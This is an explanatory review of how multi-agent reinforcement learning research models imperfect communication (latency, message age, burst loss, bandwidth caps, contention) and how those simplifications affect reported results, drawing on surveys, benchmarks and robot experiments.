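# Simulated and Real Communication Limits in Decentralized Multi-Agent Learning

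## What does decentralized mean, and where do messages enter?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. An agent may be a warehouse robot, a drone, a car or a unit in a computer game. In cooperative tasks, all agents share one reward, such as ground covered or vehicles merged without a crash. Each agent usually observes only part of the scene, so researchers often let the agents exchange messages. Training mostly happens in a simulator, where sending a message means copying a few numbers within memory. In a survey of the field, *Robust and Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that most methods assume instantaneous, reliable communication with unlimited bandwidth, but real radio links rarely meet those conditions.

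### The team as a decision problem

The standard model of such a team is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. As Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out, the model has a set of agents, a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions for each agent, and probabilities with which a joint action moves the world from one state to the next. The whole team gets one reward. Time runs in steps, all agents act at once, and the aim is the highest expected sum of rewards. No agent reads the state directly. Each has only its own observations, and so it relies on its history h, the record of what it has observed and done so far. A policy π turns histories into actions, and the decentralization sits in one formula:

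π(a | h) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × π₂(a₂ | h₂) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ)

The left side is the probability that the team takes joint action a, given every agent's history. Each factor on the right side contains only one agent's history, so robot 1 cannot brake in response to something that only robot 2 has observed.

That restriction makes good policies hard to find. Suppose two agents each have two actions and two possible observations. Over three steps, each agent can face 7 different histories, so it has 128 deterministic policies and the pair has 16,384. With a fourth step, the pair has more than a billion.

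Messages loosen the restriction, and remove it if they are perfect. Amato cites a 2002 result that if communication is instantaneous, free and noiseless, it is optimal for the agents to share all their observations at every step. The Dec-POMDP then becomes a problem for a single controller that has everyone's observations. A team that trains with perfect, unlimited messages is therefore solving a centralized problem, even if it is called decentralized.

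Training can be centralized even when execution is decentralized. In centralized training for decentralized execution, which Amato describes as the most common arrangement, the learning algorithm may use anything the simulator holds, including the true state and every agent's observations. It often feeds this information to a critic, a network that estimates how well the agents are doing and is not needed after training. Each robot then runs a policy that uses only its own information. In fully decentralized learning, each agent learns only from its own actions, its own observations and the team reward. This is the only option when agents must learn during deployment. Its main difficulty is that all the other agents change their behaviour at the same time, so the environment each agent is learning about keeps changing.

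In the textbook version of decentralized execution, agents do not communicate. Methods with learned communication add messages, and the policy then depends on the channel that carries them.

### One decision step

*A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge, 2026) derives a generic decision step from twelve recent methods. Its running example is a grid on which predators search for a stationary prey. Each predator observes only the squares around it. An encoder, usually a small neural network, turns the observation into a short vector of numbers. The predator sends this vector to the others within range, receives theirs, and combines them with its own. Its policy then uses the combined vector to choose a move. If a neighbour has found the prey, the predator can move toward it in the same step.

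In the written algorithm, one line sends messages and the next line uses the received messages. The simulated world stands still until every message arrives, but real robots keep moving in the meantime. In *A Scalable Multi-Robot Framework for Decentralized and Asynchronous Perception-Action-Communication Loops*, Agarwal, Vatnsdal and colleagues (2023) flew up to 20 small quadrotors, each running its own copy of a learned policy as several loops at different speeds. Perception refreshes 5 times a second, the network that combines messages runs 2.5 times a second, and velocity commands go out 10 times a second, so each drone issues four commands for each round of messages it combines. A buffer keeps the latest message from each neighbour, and the software empties it after use so that old messages are not reused.

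The combining step in all of these systems is a graph neural network, a neural network that operates on nodes and the links between them. Agents are the nodes, and a link joins two agents that can communicate. Leaving out the details of the links, one layer in the notation of Blumenkamp, Morad and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Real-World Multi-Robot Systems Running Decentralized GNN-Based Policies*, is:

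new hᵢ = U( hᵢ , Σⱼ M(hᵢ, hⱼ) )

Here hᵢ is the vector that agent i currently holds, not a history as before. The function M processes what arrives from neighbour j, the sum runs over all neighbours in range, and U merges the result with agent i's own vector. Training sets the weights inside M and U. A sum takes any number of terms in any order, so the same network works with three neighbours or with thirty. Each agent can also compute its own update from what it has received. In *Graph Neural Networks for Decentralized Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2019), an early example, every robot carries a local copy of the network to do this.

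One layer gives each agent information from its immediate neighbours. To get information from their neighbours' neighbours, the agents must update their vectors and transmit again, and each further hop requires another exchange. In *Scalable Perception-Action-Communication Loops with Convolutional and Graph Neural Networks* (2021), for instance, K = 3 means two exchanges.

If twenty robots each make ten decisions a second and broadcast once per decision, they send 200 broadcasts a second over a shared channel. Three rounds per decision raise that to 600. If the software sends a separate copy to each of the 19 receivers, which Blumenkamp and colleagues found to be the default in their robot middleware, the total is 11,400. The rounds also have to run one after another, so fitting three into a tenth of a second leaves about 33 milliseconds for each, which has to be enough for even the slowest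 message.

Some schemes need less communication but have drawbacks. An agent can transmit once and compute all the layers itself from what it received, but Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues point out that its representation of a neighbour may then differ from the neighbour's own. In *Learning Decentralized Controllers for Robot Swarms with Graph Neural Networks*, Tolstaya, Paulos and colleagues (2019) spread the rounds over time. Their agents make one exchange per time step and pass on what they gathered earlier, so information from k hops away is k steps old. At ten steps a second, information from three hops away is 0.3 seconds old even on a perfect network.

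### The rule, the computer and the network

"Decentralized" can describe the decision rule (each agent's action depends only on its own observations and the messages it receives), the computation (each robot runs its own policy) or the network (messages go directly from robot to robot). A system can have one of these properties without the others. In 2021, Blumenkamp and colleagues separated these properties by testing four arrangements with five wheeled robots that had to pass through a narrow gap.

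| Arrangement | Decision rule | Where it runs | How messages travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | One policy acts for all robots in step | External computer | No messages between robots; a router carries commands |
| Offboard | One local policy per robot, each on its own clock | The same external computer | Inside that computer; a router carries commands |
| Onboard over infrastructure | One local policy per robot | On each robot | Through a router |
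| Onboard ad hoc | One local policy per robot | On each robot | Directly between the robots' radios |

Even in the ad hoc arrangement, a router delivered each robot's position from an external tracking system. The 20 quadrotors of Agarwal and colleagues belong under "onboard over infrastructure". The policy runs on every drone and combines messages only from drones within 16 metres. But two Wi-Fi routers carry all the traffic between vehicles, and the 16-metre limit is set in software. Agarwal and colleagues leave fully decentralized communication to future work.

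The dependence can also come from the learning method. Half of the twelve methods that Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues reviewed use a proxy, an extra agent that takes no part in the task but collects everyone's messages, combines them and sends back the result. This is harmless during training, when the proxy is just part of the simulator. But four of the six proxy methods still need the proxy during execution, when it must have a perfect connection to every agent. That may be realistic in a warehouse but is much less so for a fleet of drones. The other six methods use distributed communication, in which agents exchange messages only with those in range, although one of them (MAGE-X) has a supervising agent that hands out goals. Amato similarly objects that researchers often describe the Multi-Agent Transformer as a method for decentralized execution, although each agent's action depends on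 the observations of all the others. Asking which single machine or link would stop the team if it failed is more useful than relying on the label "decentralized".

### From old messages to wrong positions

Latency is the time between sending a message and its arrival. Throughput is the amount of data a link actually delivers per second, often far below its rated bandwidth. Packet loss is the share of transmitted packets that never arrive. Synchronous operation means all agents observe, exchange messages and act on a common clock, as they do in most training simulators. Blumenkamp and colleagues warn that robots running on their own clocks get into situations that never came up in training.

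Message age is the most informative quantity for safety. It is the time between when information is measured and when an agent uses it. Engineers call it age of information, and *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes it from latency and throughput. In *Age of Information*, Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020) write it as t − u(t), where t is the present and u(t) is the time stamp of the freshest message received so far. Between messages, the age grows by one second per second. When a message arrives, the age drops to that message's latency and then starts to climb again, so a plot of age over time has a sawtooth shape.

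Suppose a car drives at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and broadcasts its position every 100 milliseconds, with a latency of 20 milliseconds. When a message arrives, the position in it is 20 milliseconds old and the car has moved 0.6 metres. Just before the next message arrives, that position is 120 milliseconds old and off by 3.6 metres. If two messages in a row are lost, it becomes 320 milliseconds old and off by 9.6 metres. Average latency would not reveal this problem, because every message that did arrive took 20 milliseconds.

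If an object moves at constant speed v, information of age A about its position is wrong by up to vA. The error reaches vA when the object moves in a straight line and the receiver uses the old position without correcting it. Vehicle radio researchers call the gap between a vehicle's true position and its neighbour's estimate the tracking error. *Adaptive RRI Selection Algorithms for Improved Cooperative Awareness in Decentralized NR-V2X* (2023) argues for measuring this error directly, because latency, throughput and delivery ratio alone do not capture the effect of several lost or outdated messages. *Experimental Analysis of Safety Application Reliability in V2V Networks* (2020) likewise counts the distance driven since the last reception as part of the error.

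Yates and colleagues show that a source that transmits as fast as it can may fill the queue in front of it, so its updates are old by the time they reach the receiver. Up to a point, lowering the rate gives the receiver fresher information.

A receiver can also correct for a message's age. If the message contains speed, heading and a time stamp, the receiver can move the old position forward, which removes the error unless the velocity has changed. A car that starts to brake at 8 metres per second squared right after its last successful message is about 0.4 metres from the predicted spot after 320 milliseconds. Without the correction the error would be about 9.2 metres, the distance the braking car covers in that time. But the correction works only if the clocks agree and the message contains a position, and many learned messages are vectors with no agreed meaning. A policy might learn to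 allow for their age, though it is hard to see how it would if every message in training was fresh.

The error in a delayed position report depends on speed as much as age. The quadrotors of Agarwal and colleagues flew at no more than 1.25 metres per second, so a position 0.4 seconds old (one cycle of their message-combining loop) was wrong by at most half a metre. Their satellite positioning was typically off by more than that, at 1 to 2 metres. At motorway speed, the same delay would produce an error of 12 metres. So a slow demonstration can succeed with messages that would be dangerously old on a road.

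### Four kinds of claim

The claim that a communicating team works well can mean any of four things, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

The most common claim is better task performance. Agarwal and colleagues report that their drones cover an area nearly as well as a centralized algorithm that has the full map. Another claim is robustness, meaning that performance holds up when the channel gets worse. To test this, Agarwal and colleagues dropped simulated messages at rates from 0 to 100% and measured how long the team took to approach the coverage it reached without loss. Both results concern coverage, and a team can cover a field well even if two of its drones pass too close to each other.

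A low measured collision rate is closer to what people mean by safety, but it holds only for the traffic, speeds and channel of the runs in which collisions were counted. Papers often claim more. *PPO-Based Vehicle Control for Ramp Merging Scheme Assisted by Enhanced C-V2X* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trains a controller for cars joining a main road. To its credit, it simulates the radio together with the vehicles and builds a measure of position error from message age. Its abstract states that the scheme "ensures safe and reliable vehicle operation", but the evidence for this is a set of simulations.

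The strongest claim is a proof, but every such proof is a conditional guarantee that holds only under its stated conditions. In *Robust MADER*, for example, Kondo, Figueroa and colleagues (2023) prove that a drone planner avoids collisions provided that no message takes longer than a waiting period fixed in advance. Proofs also differ in what they guarantee. Amato separates methods that keep a policy's expected cost below a limit, which still allows individual crashes, from methods that block unsafe actions at every step. Methods of the second kind often use a control barrier function, a function of the system's state that is non-negative in safe states. A safety filter built on it checks each action the policy selects and replaces any that would make the function negative.

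The multi-agent versions that Amato describes assume a known model of the motion and evaluate the function on the state itself, which the agents in a Dec-POMDP never observe directly. On a road, cars would receive part of that state by radio. After the two lost messages in the example above, a filter meant to keep cars 5 metres apart would be using a position that is off by 9.6 metres, unless it corrected for the age of the data.

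## How do papers model bandwidth, latency and message loss?

A simulator has no radio, so researchers must specify a rule, called a channel model, for what happens to a message between sender and receiver. Most channel models are one line long. In the table, m is the message that agent j sends to agent i, and m̂ is what agent i holds when it chooses its action. The table lists the models roughly from least to most realistic. Bandwidth limits come last because they restrict what an agent may send, not what happens to the message on the way.

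| Model | Rule |
|---|---|
| Perfect channel | m̂ = m |
| Fixed radius | m̂ = m if the agents are at most R apart; otherwise nothing arrives |
| Independent loss | Nothing arrives with probability p; otherwise m̂ = m |
| Gaussian noise | m̂ = m + n, where each entry of n is random with mean 0 and variance σ² |
| Bit flips | Each bit of m flips with probability pₑ |
| Two-state burst noise | Gaussian noise whose variance rises from σ² to σ² + σ_b² in a bad state |
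| Fixed delay | m̂ at step t is the message from step t − l |
| Random delay | The same, with a new l for every message |
| Cap on messages | At most K agents send in one step |
| Cap on bits | No message is longer than B bits |
| Cap on information | The entropy H(m) is at most C bits |

### Links that work or fail

A perfect channel has unlimited bandwidth, loses no messages and delivers them instantly. In CommNet (2016), for example, agents exchange several rounds of messages before each action. Simões, Lau and Reis (2020) objected in *Multi Agent Deep Learning with Cooperative Communication* that in many environments agents act at least as often as they can send a message.

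With a fixed communication radius, only distance determines whether a message arrives. Every message sent within the radius arrives intact, however many agents are transmitting, and no message arrives outside it. *Succinct and Robust Multi-Agent Communication With Temporal Message Control* (Zhang, Lin and Zhang, 2020) goes slightly further in two grid games, where an obstacle between two agents also cuts their link.

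*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) expresses such rules in one formula. Agent i receives ι × m, where m is the message and ι is 1 if the link works and 0 if it fails. ι may depend on the surroundings and on the state of the two agents. With a fixed radius, ι depends only on distance. With independent loss, ι is drawn at random for each link independently, so a single broadcast may reach one teammate and miss another. In principle, the formula covers caves, water and ordinary wireless networks. But it can't represent a message that arrives late and is still somewhat useful, because each message must count as either delivered or lost.

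Independent loss is the easiest defect to add because it needs only one number, the probability p that a message is lost. The loss rate doesn't depend on how far apart the agents are or how many are transmitting. Long runs of losses are rare because each message is lost independently of the others.

A model of message loss also needs a rule for what the receiver gets when a message is lost. In A3C2, the method of Simões, Lau and Reis, a message reaches the other agents one step after it is sent, and it is lost with a set probability. When that happens, the receiver's policy gets a default value, which was all zeros in the experiments. The policy has no separate signal that a message is missing, and a real message could also be all zeros because each of its entries lies between −1 and 1.

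A3C2 can also blend messages sent at the same time, so that, with a fixed probability, the receiver gets only their sum or average. Simões and colleagues compare this to people talking at once. It is a rudimentary model of contention, the competition between transmitters for one channel, because the probability does not rise as more agents transmit. Digital radios also tend to lose colliding packets altogether rather than receive a blend of them.

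### Noise on the message

Gaussian noise and bit flips alter a message without removing it. They describe the raw radio signal better than what a robot's software receives, because Wi-Fi and vehicle radios add a checksum to each packet and the receiver discards any packet that fails the check. The policy then receives no message, and hardly ever a slightly wrong one.

*Effective Communications* (Tung, Kobus and colleagues, 2021) models the raw signal and makes the noisy channel part of the environment. Each agent's action consists of a move and a signal, and its observation consists of what it senses and what comes out of the channel. A conditional probability, P(received signals | sent signals), describes the channel. The agents may use the channel M times per step, so M serves as the bandwidth. They don't know the conditional probability and have to learn by trial and error which signals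 get through.

The test used two agents on a grid: a guide that sees the whole grid but cannot move, and a scout that sees nothing but can make 16 different moves based on the guide's signals. Each step lowers the score by one point until the scout reaches a treasure. Tung and colleagues compared a pair trained together over the noisy channel with a conventional design, in which a policy trained without noise picks the move and a standard error-correcting code protects the signal. The code turns the 4 bits that identify a move into 7 and can correct one flipped bit. If each bit flips with probability 0.2, the scout decodes the wrong move 42% of the time, because two or more of the seven bits have flipped.

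The pair trained together needed fewer steps on average. It had learned signals that often still produced a similar move when damaged, and in one illustrated run the scout headed roughly the right way despite three flipped bits. Both designs did worse than the same standard code carrying perfect instructions, so part of the shortfall came from imperfect learning rather than the channel.

The experiment has one link in one direction, with no delay and no other transmitters. Its strength is that agents cannot do the task without messages. Tung and colleagues point out that in the one earlier noisy-channel study they discuss, agents trained without communication would have scored higher than the communicating agents did. Researchers can learn little about the channel from a robustness test on such a task.

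Related work models an attacker instead of random noise. Several of the defences that Liu and colleagues review assume that the received message differs from the sent one by at most a set amount, ‖m − m̂‖ ≤ ε. A robustness proof under that assumption covers a lost message only if the default value that replaces it is within ε of the original.

### Bursts

Losses on real wireless links tend to come in runs. Papers usually model this as a channel that switches between a good and a bad state. Let a be the chance of going from good to bad, and b the chance of staying bad. A bad spell then lasts 1/(1 − b) steps on average, and the fraction of time the channel is bad is a/(a + 1 − b). Bad steps cluster only if b is larger than a.

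In their burst noise model, Tung and colleagues set a and b, the probabilities of entering and staying in the bad state, to the same value, either 0.1 or 0.2. The next state therefore does not depend on the current one, and a bad spell lasts 1.1 or 1.25 steps on average. This is a reasonable model of occasional strong noise, such as from a passing transmitter, but it does not produce bursts in the usual sense.

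Zhang and colleagues modelled packet loss from measurements. They sent 50-byte packets between two Raspberry Pi computers through a Wi-Fi access point, 100,000 at a time, with light, medium or heavy background traffic. For each traffic condition, they fitted a multi-state model to 100 recordings. State 0 means no loss, and state i means a run of i lost packets. The three fitted models lose 1.5%, 8.2% and 15.6% of packets on average.

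This is the most realistic loss model among these early works, but its losses come from one pair of devices and do not depend on where the simulated agents are or how much they send. A team that doubles its traffic therefore loses the same share of messages as before. The model also has no latency.

### Delay

With a fixed delay of l steps, every agent acts on messages from l steps ago. In one method that Liu and colleagues review, a small memory network processes the history of delayed messages to help the agent estimate what its teammates are doing now. A constant delay is presumably the easiest kind to learn to compensate for, because the policy always has to predict the same number of steps ahead.

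Random delay is harder to handle than fixed delay because messages can arrive out of order, and several sent at different times can arrive together. CoDe, another method in the survey, draws each delay from a normal distribution. That distribution is symmetric, so very long delays are as rare as very short ones. It also allows negative delays, which an implementation has to cut off. Most simulators also count time in whole steps, so at ten decisions a second, a latency of 20 milliseconds has to be rounded to either 0 or 100 milliseconds.

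Both models treat the delay as given. DACOM, which Liu and colleagues also describe, lets each agent choose how long to wait for messages. The agent uses the messages that arrive within that time, but waiting postpones its own action. Agents also observe the current latency and data rate of their links. This is closer to the choice a moving robot faces, since braking sooner may be worth more than waiting for another message.

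### Three meanings of bandwidth

Some methods cap the number of messages. SchedNet (2019) learns which K agents should send in each step. Zhang and colleagues tested SchedNet with about half the team sending, and attributed its weaker results to urgent messages being delayed until their senders were scheduled.

Other methods limit message size. An A3C2 message with eight on-off outputs is one byte. Simões and colleagues varied the number of entries per message and found that even one number helped in all four of their own tasks. In one task, 40 simulated vehicles cross intersections, and one number was enough to signal whether a vehicle was going to turn. Two separately trained populations learned opposite conventions for this signal.

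The most abstract limit is on a message's entropy, H(m) = −Σ P(m) log₂ P(m), which is the average number of bits that the best possible code would need for it. If an agent reports "nothing new" in 90% of steps and "prey found" in the other 10%, the entropy is about 0.47 bits. But if the agent transmits at every step, each report still takes a whole packet, with addresses and a checksum, and a turn on the channel. Low entropy saves airtime only if the designer uses it to send fewer or shorter packets. Liu and colleagues report that agents trained with NDQ, a method that penalizes entropy during training, can drop over 80% of their messages in StarCraft, a computer war game, without playing worse.

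Temporal message control, the method of Zhang and colleagues, gets its savings from repetition. An agent transmits at step t if

‖m(t) − m_last‖ ≥ δ, or if more than w steps have passed since it last transmitted.

Here m_last is the last message the agent sent, so a slow drift eventually triggers a transmission even if no single step changes much. Each receiver stores the latest message from every teammate and uses it for up to w steps (six in the StarCraft tests). A message contains one number for each possible action. The receiver adds these numbers to its own estimates of each action's value and takes the action with the highest total. Training penalizes messages that change quickly and rewards a clear gap between the best and second-best actions, so that a slightly outdated message seldom changes the choice.

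Zhang and colleagues trained agents without message loss, then tested them in StarCraft under their three measured loss models. Under heavy loss, the win rates of SchedNet and of VBC, which suppresses messages that vary little, fell to zero on all four maps. Temporal message control did best overall. But the comparison partly tests how each method replaces lost messages. Temporal message control could reuse an old message, while the other methods received zeros. A designer could give those methods a buffer of old messages too.

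When a message is lost, the receiver uses the older one in its buffer. On one map, with the penalty on quick changes in place, 93% of the messages lost within w steps of the last delivery were nearly identical to the message the receiver already had. The other 7% had new content. The sender records a message as sent whether or not it arrived, so after such a loss the receiver acts on the old content until the next change, the next scheduled transmission or the expiry of the stored message. At ten decisions a second, six steps take 0.6 seconds, in which a car at 30 metres per second travels 18 metres. The drones of Agarwal and colleagues avoid acting on old content by emptying the buffer after use, but they then have no message to use when a new one fails to arrive.

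The communication savings in these papers are also hard to convert into bytes or airtime. Zhang and colleagues report the share of agent pairs that communicate in a step, and by this measure SchedNet used 3.7 times as much communication as their method. On a shared radio channel, however, one broadcast can serve every pair that includes the sender, so the number of pairs doesn't determine either quantity.

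*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* observes that work on bandwidth usually treats the rest of the channel as ideal, and this is still mostly true. *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth* (2026) presents a method for links whose capacity varies, but its agents broadcast at every step with no protocol for sharing the channel. The paper acknowledges that its model leaves out packet loss, propagation delay and links that work better in one direction than the other, and that these could matter a great deal for underwater robots.

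### How often do papers test these constraints?

Liu and colleagues judge that most methods across the field assume ideal communication. The survey by Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues, which compares twelve graph-based methods, allows a count for a small part of the field. Its list of tested constraints has eleven entries because it omits two methods that exchange no messages after training and splits another into its two variants.

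| Constraint | Entries that test or account for it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Limited range | 7 |
| Noisy messages | 2 |
| Limited bandwidth | 1 |
| Message loss | 1 |
| Latency | Not listed as a category |

The figure for range is less encouraging than it looks, because the seven entries are the ones without a proxy, where limited range is part of the design. Only MAGEC, a method for patrolling robots, was tested with message loss, and with at most six agents, whereas the largest teams in the survey have 60. No entry combines limited bandwidth with message loss. Twelve prominent methods are not a random sample, and some papers do focus on bad channels, as the examples above show, but the count fits the broader judgement. Although the survey covers realistic constraints, it has no category for latency, so it doesn't show whether any of the methods were tested with it.

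### Why the perfect channel persists

Speed is one reason to pass messages between agents by copying arrays instead of simulating each packet. Zhang and colleagues trained each algorithm 15 times on each of six StarCraft maps, for ten million episodes each time. That is 900 million episodes per algorithm, with messages at every step. Copying an array takes almost no time, but a packet simulator would have to work out packet paths billions of times.

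Assuming a perfect channel also makes it easier to compare methods on shared benchmarks, because a perfect channel needs no settings. A paper that adds defects has to choose their severity, and labels such as "heavy" mean different things in different papers. For Zhang and colleagues, "heavy" loss means 15.6% of packets. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* it means either a model with eight channel states or a communication threshold of one distance unit. The same policy, trained with perfect links for a chase game, scored 75.9 on the perfect channel, 54.4 under the eight-state model and 1.5 under the distance threshold. The scores vary widely around these averages, but the gap between the two "heavy" channels is large. The paper suggests that its periods of poor connection may have been too rare or too short to do much harm, and that episodes of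 only 25 steps may have hidden some of the effect.

The third reason is that training in A3C2 and many other methods works backwards through the message. The algorithm computes how a small change in the received numbers would have improved the receiver's action, and adjusts the sender accordingly. A perfect channel passes this correction on unchanged. Gaussian noise does too, because adding noise n to the message m leaves the derivative of the received message m̂ with respect to m at 1. This may help explain why Gaussian noise is so common. Rounding a message to bits blocks the correction, since a small change in the input usually doesn't change the output. Tung and colleagues got around this by treating the signal as an action and learning from the reward alone, but learning on the bit-flip channel was slow.

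Assuming a perfect channel is sometimes reasonable. If the question is whether agents can learn a useful code at all, or which of two ways of combining messages works better, channel defects only make the answer harder to see. Agents joined by cable, or running as programs on one computer, may have nearly ideal links. A perfect link also shows how much there is to gain. Tung and colleagues, for example, use the number of steps the scout would need without noise as the limit for every noisy design.

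That limit applies to the task, however, and does not predict how a policy trained on perfect links will perform on bad ones. In all four tasks of *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors*, such a policy did worse on the harshest distance-limited channel than a baseline without communication. In the chase game, it scored 1.5 against the baseline's 71.2. The baseline's scores are odd, because it scored only 5.2 on the perfect channel, and the channel should make no difference to agents that do not communicate. Perhaps the baseline was given messages in testing that were absent in training. If so, both policies failed because the test channel differed from the one they were trained on.

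## Which simplifications of the channel change the results?

A simplified channel model is harmless if a policy would behave much the same on a real link. Many simulators assume that each message loss is independent of the last, that agents' behaviour has no effect on the network, and that all agents act at the same time. Each assumption can change a result, though not always for the worse.

### Losses that come in runs

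Suppose a robot sends every message twice over a link that loses 40% of packets on average. If losses are independent, both copies fail with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so duplication appears to be an easy way to cut message loss from 40% to 16%.

Now suppose the link switches between a good state, in which it loses 2% of packets, and a bad state, in which it loses 95%. For the average to stay at 40%, the fraction of time π in the bad state must satisfy

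0.02 × (1 − π) + 0.95 × π = 0.40

so π is about 0.41. Two copies sent in quick succession usually meet the same state. If they always do, the chance of losing both is

0.59 × 0.02² + 0.41 × 0.95² ≈ 0.37

The second copy doubles the traffic and only reduces the undelivered share from 40% to 37%.

Waiting before sending the second copy helps, because the link may have recovered by then. If ρ is the correlation between the channel's states at the two sending times, the chance of losing both copies is about 0.16 + 0.21ρ. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) uses a burst channel with a correlation of 0.8 from one step to the next. At that correlation, sending the second copy one step later leaves 33% of messages undelivered, and sending it five steps later leaves 23%. But at ten steps a second, a copy sent five steps later carries information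 that is half a second old.

For safety, the longest gap between messages matters more than the average loss, because one long gap can be enough for a crash. At 40% independent loss, a run of losses lasts 1.7 messages on average. The burst channel of Lott and Honary loses every packet in its bad state, and at the same average loss its runs last 8.3 messages, yet a paper could describe either channel as having "40% packet loss". The chance that the last five messages all failed is 1% on the independent channel and 24% on the burst channel. Over an hour at ten messages a second, the longest expected run of losses is about 11 messages on the independent channel and about 60 on the burst channel. A car at 30 metres per second travels 33 metres during the shorter gap and about 180 metres during the longer one.

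Researchers in at least one neighbouring field nevertheless usually assume that losses are independent. *Robust Remote Reinforcement Learning over Unreliable Communication Channels using Homomorphic State Encoding* (2025) studies a controller that receives its observations over a radio link and presents its two-state channel as a generalization of the independent losses that earlier work typically considers.

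### Duplication and stale data in AgentComm-Bench

*AgentComm-Bench* (Bansal and Gangwani, 2026) tested duplication in simulation as part of a wider stress test. Four agents work on a 20-by-20 grid. In the navigation task, a coordinator sends each agent its current target, and each agent has 50 steps to visit three targets in turn. In the search task, the coordinator sends agents to zones to look for 20 hidden objects. In the perception task, each agent observes a quarter of the scene, and the agents merge their maps of 30 objects.

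The benchmark applies six impairments, one at a time, at eleven levels each, with 30 episodes per condition. It compares no communication, full messages, compressed messages, messages sent only when there is enough to report, and ResilientComm, a method that sends everything twice and gives older messages less weight. The table shows the results for full messages at the harshest levels. The perception score, F1, is high only if most reported objects are real and most real objects are reported.

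| Impairment | Harshest level | Navigation targets reached | Perception F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.7% | 95.8% |
| Latency | 500 milliseconds | 65.8% | 95.8% |
| Packet loss | 80%, independent | 10.0% | 95.8% |
| Bandwidth | Cut to zero | 3.6% | 95.8% |
| Agents out of step | Up to 10 steps | 52.2% | 95.8% |
| Stale memory | No refresh for 20 steps | 2.5% | 14.0% |
| Conflicting observations | 40% corrupted | About 49% | 14.0% |
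| For comparison: silence | – | 3.6% | 95.8% |

(The 49% figure is calculated from the average drop over the six impairments.) The impairments reduced performance less in search, because even perfect messages raised the share of hidden objects found only from 20.7% to 26.8%. Stale memory still cut the score by two thirds.

The collapse in navigation results partly from the task. An agent without a message wanders at random. Its target changes only when the agent reaches it, so an agent that kept heading for the last target it received would waste only a few steps per target, even with 80% of messages lost. The drop to 10.0% suggests that the simulated agents did not do this.

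At 40% independent loss, duplication raised the navigation score from 55.0% to 86.1%. On a burst channel with the same average loss and the two states used in the calculation above, it raised the score from 58.3% to 68.3%, about a third as much. That gain is still larger than a drop in undelivered messages from 40% to 37% would suggest, so the simulated link may sometimes have changed state between copies. Each score is based on only 360 targets, so a difference of a few points could be chance. Without duplication, the scores on the two channels were close, at 55.0% and 58.3%. A task score averages over good and bad periods, so it can miss the long gaps in communication that matter for safety.

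Duplicate copies also compete with content for bandwidth. When Bansal and Gangwani gave every method the same number of bits, ResilientComm reached only 34.2% of targets even without loss. It encodes a target as a list of 400 numbers, one per square, with a 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else. To fit two copies within the budget, ResilientComm cut the list in half, so targets in the second half of the grid were never sent. The full list takes 12,800 bits, but 9 bits are enough to number 400 squares, so two copies would have fitted easily in a more compact code. The size of the penalty therefore comes from the wasteful message format.

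In perception, sharing stale or conflicting data was much worse than sharing nothing, because the agents merge their maps by taking the maximum for each square. A square counts as occupied if any agent reports an object there, so an outdated or corrupted message adds objects that are not there, and no other agent's report can remove them. Losing a message did no harm, since each agent's own view was already good enough. Giving old messages less weight made no difference at any setting tested.

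The score of 14.0% is also what a map would get if it marked all 400 squares as occupied, since it would find all 30 objects but only 7.5% of its marks would be right. The merged map had apparently filled up completely. This shows a weakness in the merging rule, but not how much slightly stale data would harm a better rule.

The benchmark has other limits, most of which Bansal and Gangwani acknowledge. It is a grid world with hand-written strategies, so it doesn't show how a learned policy would react. Its perception task gains nothing from communication even on a perfect channel. In navigation, compressed messages scored the same as full ones because rounding preserves a single 1 among zeros. The benchmark also doesn't model contention, so the simulated channel gets no busier even though ResilientComm transmits twice as much as competing methods.

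### Agents that load their own channel

On a shared radio channel, extra copies of a message would compete with other robots' messages. A robot also weakens its own links when it drives away or goes behind a wall. The messages lost as a result change where the robots go next, and a simulation with a fixed loss rate leaves out this feedback.

*Learning Practical Communication Strategies in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to combine a task environment with a wireless one. Predators again search for a stationary prey, here on a 10 by 10 grid. Signals weaken with distance, and a barrier on the grid blocks movement and weakens signals that cross it. To transmit, an agent waits for a random number of short time slots and then listens. If the channel is quiet, it transmits with probability 0.3; otherwise it draws a new waiting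 time. A receiver can decode a message only if the signal is about 30 or 100 times as strong as interference and noise together, depending on the task.

Each agent chooses how to move and whether to transmit. It observes the strength of the signals it receives, from which it can infer something about distances and barriers. An agent with important information could learn to move closer to its teammates before sending it. Messages sent in one step reach the receiver's policy in the next, so the random channel becomes part of the environment and training never has to backpropagate through it.

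In this setting, sending more messages can leave agents with less information. CommNet, whose agents all broadcast at every step, learned erratically. In a second game, two lumberjacks must stand next to a tree to fell it, and the trees weaken radio signals. TarMAC, whose agents also broadcast at every step, did worse in this game than QMIX, whose agents send nothing.

*Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Krishnamachari, 2026) extended this work with a method called CLOVER. With four predators on the 10 by 10 grid, agents that communicated through TarMAC and trained with QMIX took 43.0 steps to finish, compared with 25.0 for QMIX agents that did not communicate and 19.7 for CLOVER agents. During training, CLOVER uses the record of which messages got through to estimate how much each agent contributed. Without that feature, CLOVER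 agents finished in 21.4 steps, so most of their advantage over TarMAC comes from how they send and combine messages.

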